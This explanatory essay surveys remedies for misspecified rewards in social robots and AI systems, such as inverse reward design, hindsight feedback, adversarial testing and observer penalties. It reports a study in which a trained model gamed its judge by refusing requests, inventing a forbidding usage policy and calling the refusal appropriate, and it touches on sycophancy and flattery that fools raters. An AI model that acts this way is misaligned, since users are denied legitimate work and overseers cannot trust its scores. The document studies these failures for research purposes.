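Suppose a designer rewards a robot for smiles after testing it only in calm conversations. The objectives "people should smile" and "people should smile without being frightened" would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the robot treats both as possible. It then plans for the worst case. If a joke is worth 0.5 under either objective, and a loud bang is worth 0.6 under the first but −0.5 under the second, the robot tells the joke.

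Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated version of their lava example, where the robot had to reach a target. A robot that optimised the reward exactly as written often crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training began to give different readings, as the robot then headed for a target that both sensors detected.

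The method did less well when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types and the reward depended on its output. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, so the robot couldn't tell that the lava was new. Kingsford's Social Reward Function has the same structure, because it must assign every face to one of seven known emotions before giving a reward. A robot using it might never detect that a nervous laugh was unlike the laughs in its tests.

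Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they suggest that it ask the designer instead. With one version of their planner, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. A companion robot built this way might refuse to try a new game its owner would love. The experiments were also small and used reward functions that added up weighted features. The method assumes that designers' mistakes are random, but believing that all laughter is good is a systematic mistake.

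### Discounting feedback that does not fit

Inverse reward design can work only if the right objective is among the possibilities the robot considers. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied what to do when it isn't. In their example, someone pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot tracks the arm's height above the table but not its distance from people, and the push happens to lower the arm slightly. With an ordinary learning rule, the robot infers that the person wants the arm closer to the table.

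Bobu and colleagues' robot asks whether the push was an efficient way to lower the arm. It calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about and compares the two:

efficiency = k / (2 × (actual effort − smallest effort))

Here k is the number of joint forces the person can affect, and effort is the sum of their squares. For an arm with seven joints and an actual effort of 10, a smallest effort of 9 gives an efficiency of 3.5, and the person probably did mean to change the height. A smallest effort of 3 gives an efficiency of 0.5, and they probably meant something else. The robot uses examples from earlier participants to convert the efficiency into a probability that the push was relevant, and learns less from the push when that probability is low.

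Twelve people then pushed a robot arm to correct its movements as it carried a cup. The robot could represent what they wanted to correct in only half of the tasks. In the tasks where it could not, the cautious robot's movements stayed significantly closer to what people wanted than those of a robot that learned from every push. In the other tasks, there was no significant difference. Participants also noticed less unintended learning in the cautious robot, but they did not find it significantly better at completing the task.

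This countermeasure is one of the few that researchers have tested with people and a physical robot. It keeps the arm from learning the wrong lesson, but the arm still doesn't learn to keep its distance. It is also hard to apply to smiles and laughs, which lack the direction and measurable effort of a push, so a robot can't compare a laugh with the smallest one that would have communicated the same wish. A robot would need another test of relevance, such as whether anything it had just done could plausibly have caused the laugh.

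Any such test depends on assumptions about what the person could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like paying more. In simulations, many such mistakes did no harm on average, but the worst led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

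Polite smiles create the same risk. A guest may feel unable to frown at the host's robot. If the robot assumes the guest could just as easily have frowned, it will treat the smile as a strong endorsement.

### Judging the system by what happened

If people react before they know whether the system has served them well, better inference can't make up for that. For example, a false promise about a television can earn a good rating before the customer opens the box, but rarely afterwards. *Hindsight feedback* is collected once people know the outcome. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, training on this feedback cut regret by almost two-thirds.

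A home robot could ask in the evening whether its morning reminder had been useful. It would have far fewer judgements to learn from, and would have to record which action each one was about. Ratings would still miss some outcomes, as when someone follows bad advice and blames themselves for the result. The robot may also have changed what the person wants by the time it asks. Later ratings would not have captured the lower satisfaction with social life among users of the sycophantic chatbot.

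Designers need measures that play no part in training, such as an exercise coach's effect on fitness or how often a companion robot's owner sees friends. These measures should differ in kind from the reward. When Eisenstein and colleagues assessed their systems with a reward model trained on the same preferences, the results looked better and showed less reward hacking than when they used a separate language model that had not seen that data.

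Finding an independent judge is harder for conversation than for mathematics. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders. Which system looked better on those prompts would therefore depend on which model the designer used.

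A separate measure also loses its independence if designers use it too often to choose between versions. If a team tests 20 versions of a robot and keeps the one that scores best on a well-being questionnaire, it has optimised for the questionnaire, even though no robot trained on it. Testing the chosen version on new people would show how much of its score was luck.

### Searching for failures on purpose

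Kingsford proposed looking for loopholes in the Social Reward Function before a robot finds them by accident. An adversarial agent would learn to produce behaviour that earns a high social reward but a low rating from human judges. In effect, its own reward would be

social reward − human rating

A robot that made people laugh nervously would do well on this measure, unlike one that made them happy. Engineers could add the failures found this way to the training data, correct the reward function and search again. Kingsford also expected ordinary training to expose loopholes, since any learning robot is rewarded for finding them. These were all suggestions for future research.

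The proposal conflicts with Kingsford's own view that engineers cannot simulate the people a social robot meets. An agent that learns by trial and error would therefore have to startle or upset real people many times, and human judges would have to rate the results. Searching recorded or computer-generated video would be safer and could reveal faces that the recogniser misreads, but it couldn't show how a person would respond to something no robot had tried.

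Training can lead a language model to answers that fool a judge, even when nobody intends it. In Liu and colleagues' study, one system trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and declare its refusal appropriate. These answers won about 90% of comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative writing test, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Until the researchers examined the answers, judges that reasoned had seemed to solve the reward hacking problem, because the systems trained with them also scored well with a stronger judge. The researchers had already added rules to the judge's instructions to block answers designed to earn high scores.

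Adversarial testing is better at proving that a reward is unsafe than that it is safe. A search that finds nothing may have been too short, or may have lacked an action that the finished robot will have. The testing also depends on judges who would notice the problem. People who like being flattered might give a flattering robot high ratings, and the test would then not report the flattery as a failure.

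### Using reactions to correct other objectives

Kingsford's idea is to penalise an AI system when unaware observers look displeased. The penalty could apply to systems with entirely different goals, such as a recommendation system rewarded for clicks. The Social Reward Function would detect the displeasure, and the penalty should discourage extreme behaviour that the original reward encourages by mistake.

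Kingsford again argues from human cooperation. If people can build stable societies by relying on one another's outward signs, those signs must carry a good deal of information about what people value.

The case for penalising what observers dislike is stronger still if the penalty only has to catch extremes. Observers would only need to react against something awful, not judge whether one recommendation was slightly better than another. They also wouldn't be regular users, so the system would have had little chance to make them dependent on it. And harmful behaviour would have to score well on the original objective without displeasing the observers, which should be harder than doing either alone.

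People rely on much more than facial expressions when they cooperate. They ask questions, remember broken promises, warn one another and punish cheats. Even so, a charming fraudster can do well for years. Observers can react only to harm they see and understand. A dangerous insulin dose may look like any other number on a screen, and a recommendation may seem harmless to someone who doesn't know it is the fiftieth of its kind that day.

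Another problem is that a penalty large enough to deter harmful actions can also deter useful ones. Suppose a harmful action earns a system 10 points, observers see 1% of its actions, and the software detects their displeasure half the time. The penalty must then exceed 10 / (0.01 × 0.5), or 2,000 points, to outweigh the gain on average. If the software also mistakes 5% of ordinary reactions for displeasure, the system loses an average of 0.01 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 1 point for each harmless action. A useful action worth half a point would therefore lose points overall. Such false alarms are likely, since neutral scenes received negative scores on average in Kingsford's YouTube test.

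The main problem is that the penalty is itself a proxy, as Kingsford acknowledges. A system trained to avoid it can improve its behaviour or just make it look more pleasant to observers. If the penalty and the reward share an error, the penalty gives no protection against it. For example, a flattering video could earn both clicks from users and smiles from observers. Ensembles fail in the same way when all their members make the same mistake.

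Kingsford suggests that society could add up everyone's social rewards, giving extra weight to people who are worse off, and that AI systems could then safely maximise the total. Even with ideal weights, this method would count differences in expressiveness as differences in well-being. If two people were equally content but one smiled half as much, the system would treat the one who smiled less as worse off and direct more help to them.

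People could treat the observers' displeasure as a reason to investigate what the system had done, rather than turn it into a reward. If the results of those investigations stayed out of training, the policy would have no direct incentive to hide its failures, though the observers would still not react to harm they could not see.

### Which remedy addresses which failure

| Link | Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
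|---|---|---|---|
| What the person feels | Judgements after the outcome | Behaviour that pleases now and disappoints later | Harm that people never notice, and changed preferences |
| What the person feels | Outcome measures kept out of training | Mistaking more reactions for better service | Anything the measures omit |
| What the person shows | Discounting feedback that doesn't fit | Wrong lessons from corrections | The right lesson, and reactions with no measurable effort |
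| What the recogniser reads | Ensembles with cautious scoring | Mistakes made by one model | Mistakes that all the models share |
| How the system adds up readings | Low weight on reactions | Large sacrifices of helpfulness | Small sacrifices |
| How the system adds up readings | Helpfulness constraint (untested in the heart experiment) | Trading away too much helpfulness for reactions | Errors in the helpfulness score |
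| What the policy does | KL penalty | Bizarre behaviour | Hacks that look normal |
| What the policy does | Early stopping | Losses after the peak | Errors exploited before the peak |
| What the policy does | Gradient regularisation | Narrow errors in the reward | Broad errors in the reward |
| What the policy does | Inverse reward design | Harm in situations the designer didn't foresee | Systematic design mistakes, and missed opportunities |
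| Any link | Adversarial agents (Kingsford's version untested) | Loopholes that the search can reach | Failures that the judges don't recognise |
| Any link | Penalty from unaware observers (untested) | Extreme behaviour that visibly upsets people | Hidden harm, and harm that looks pleasant |
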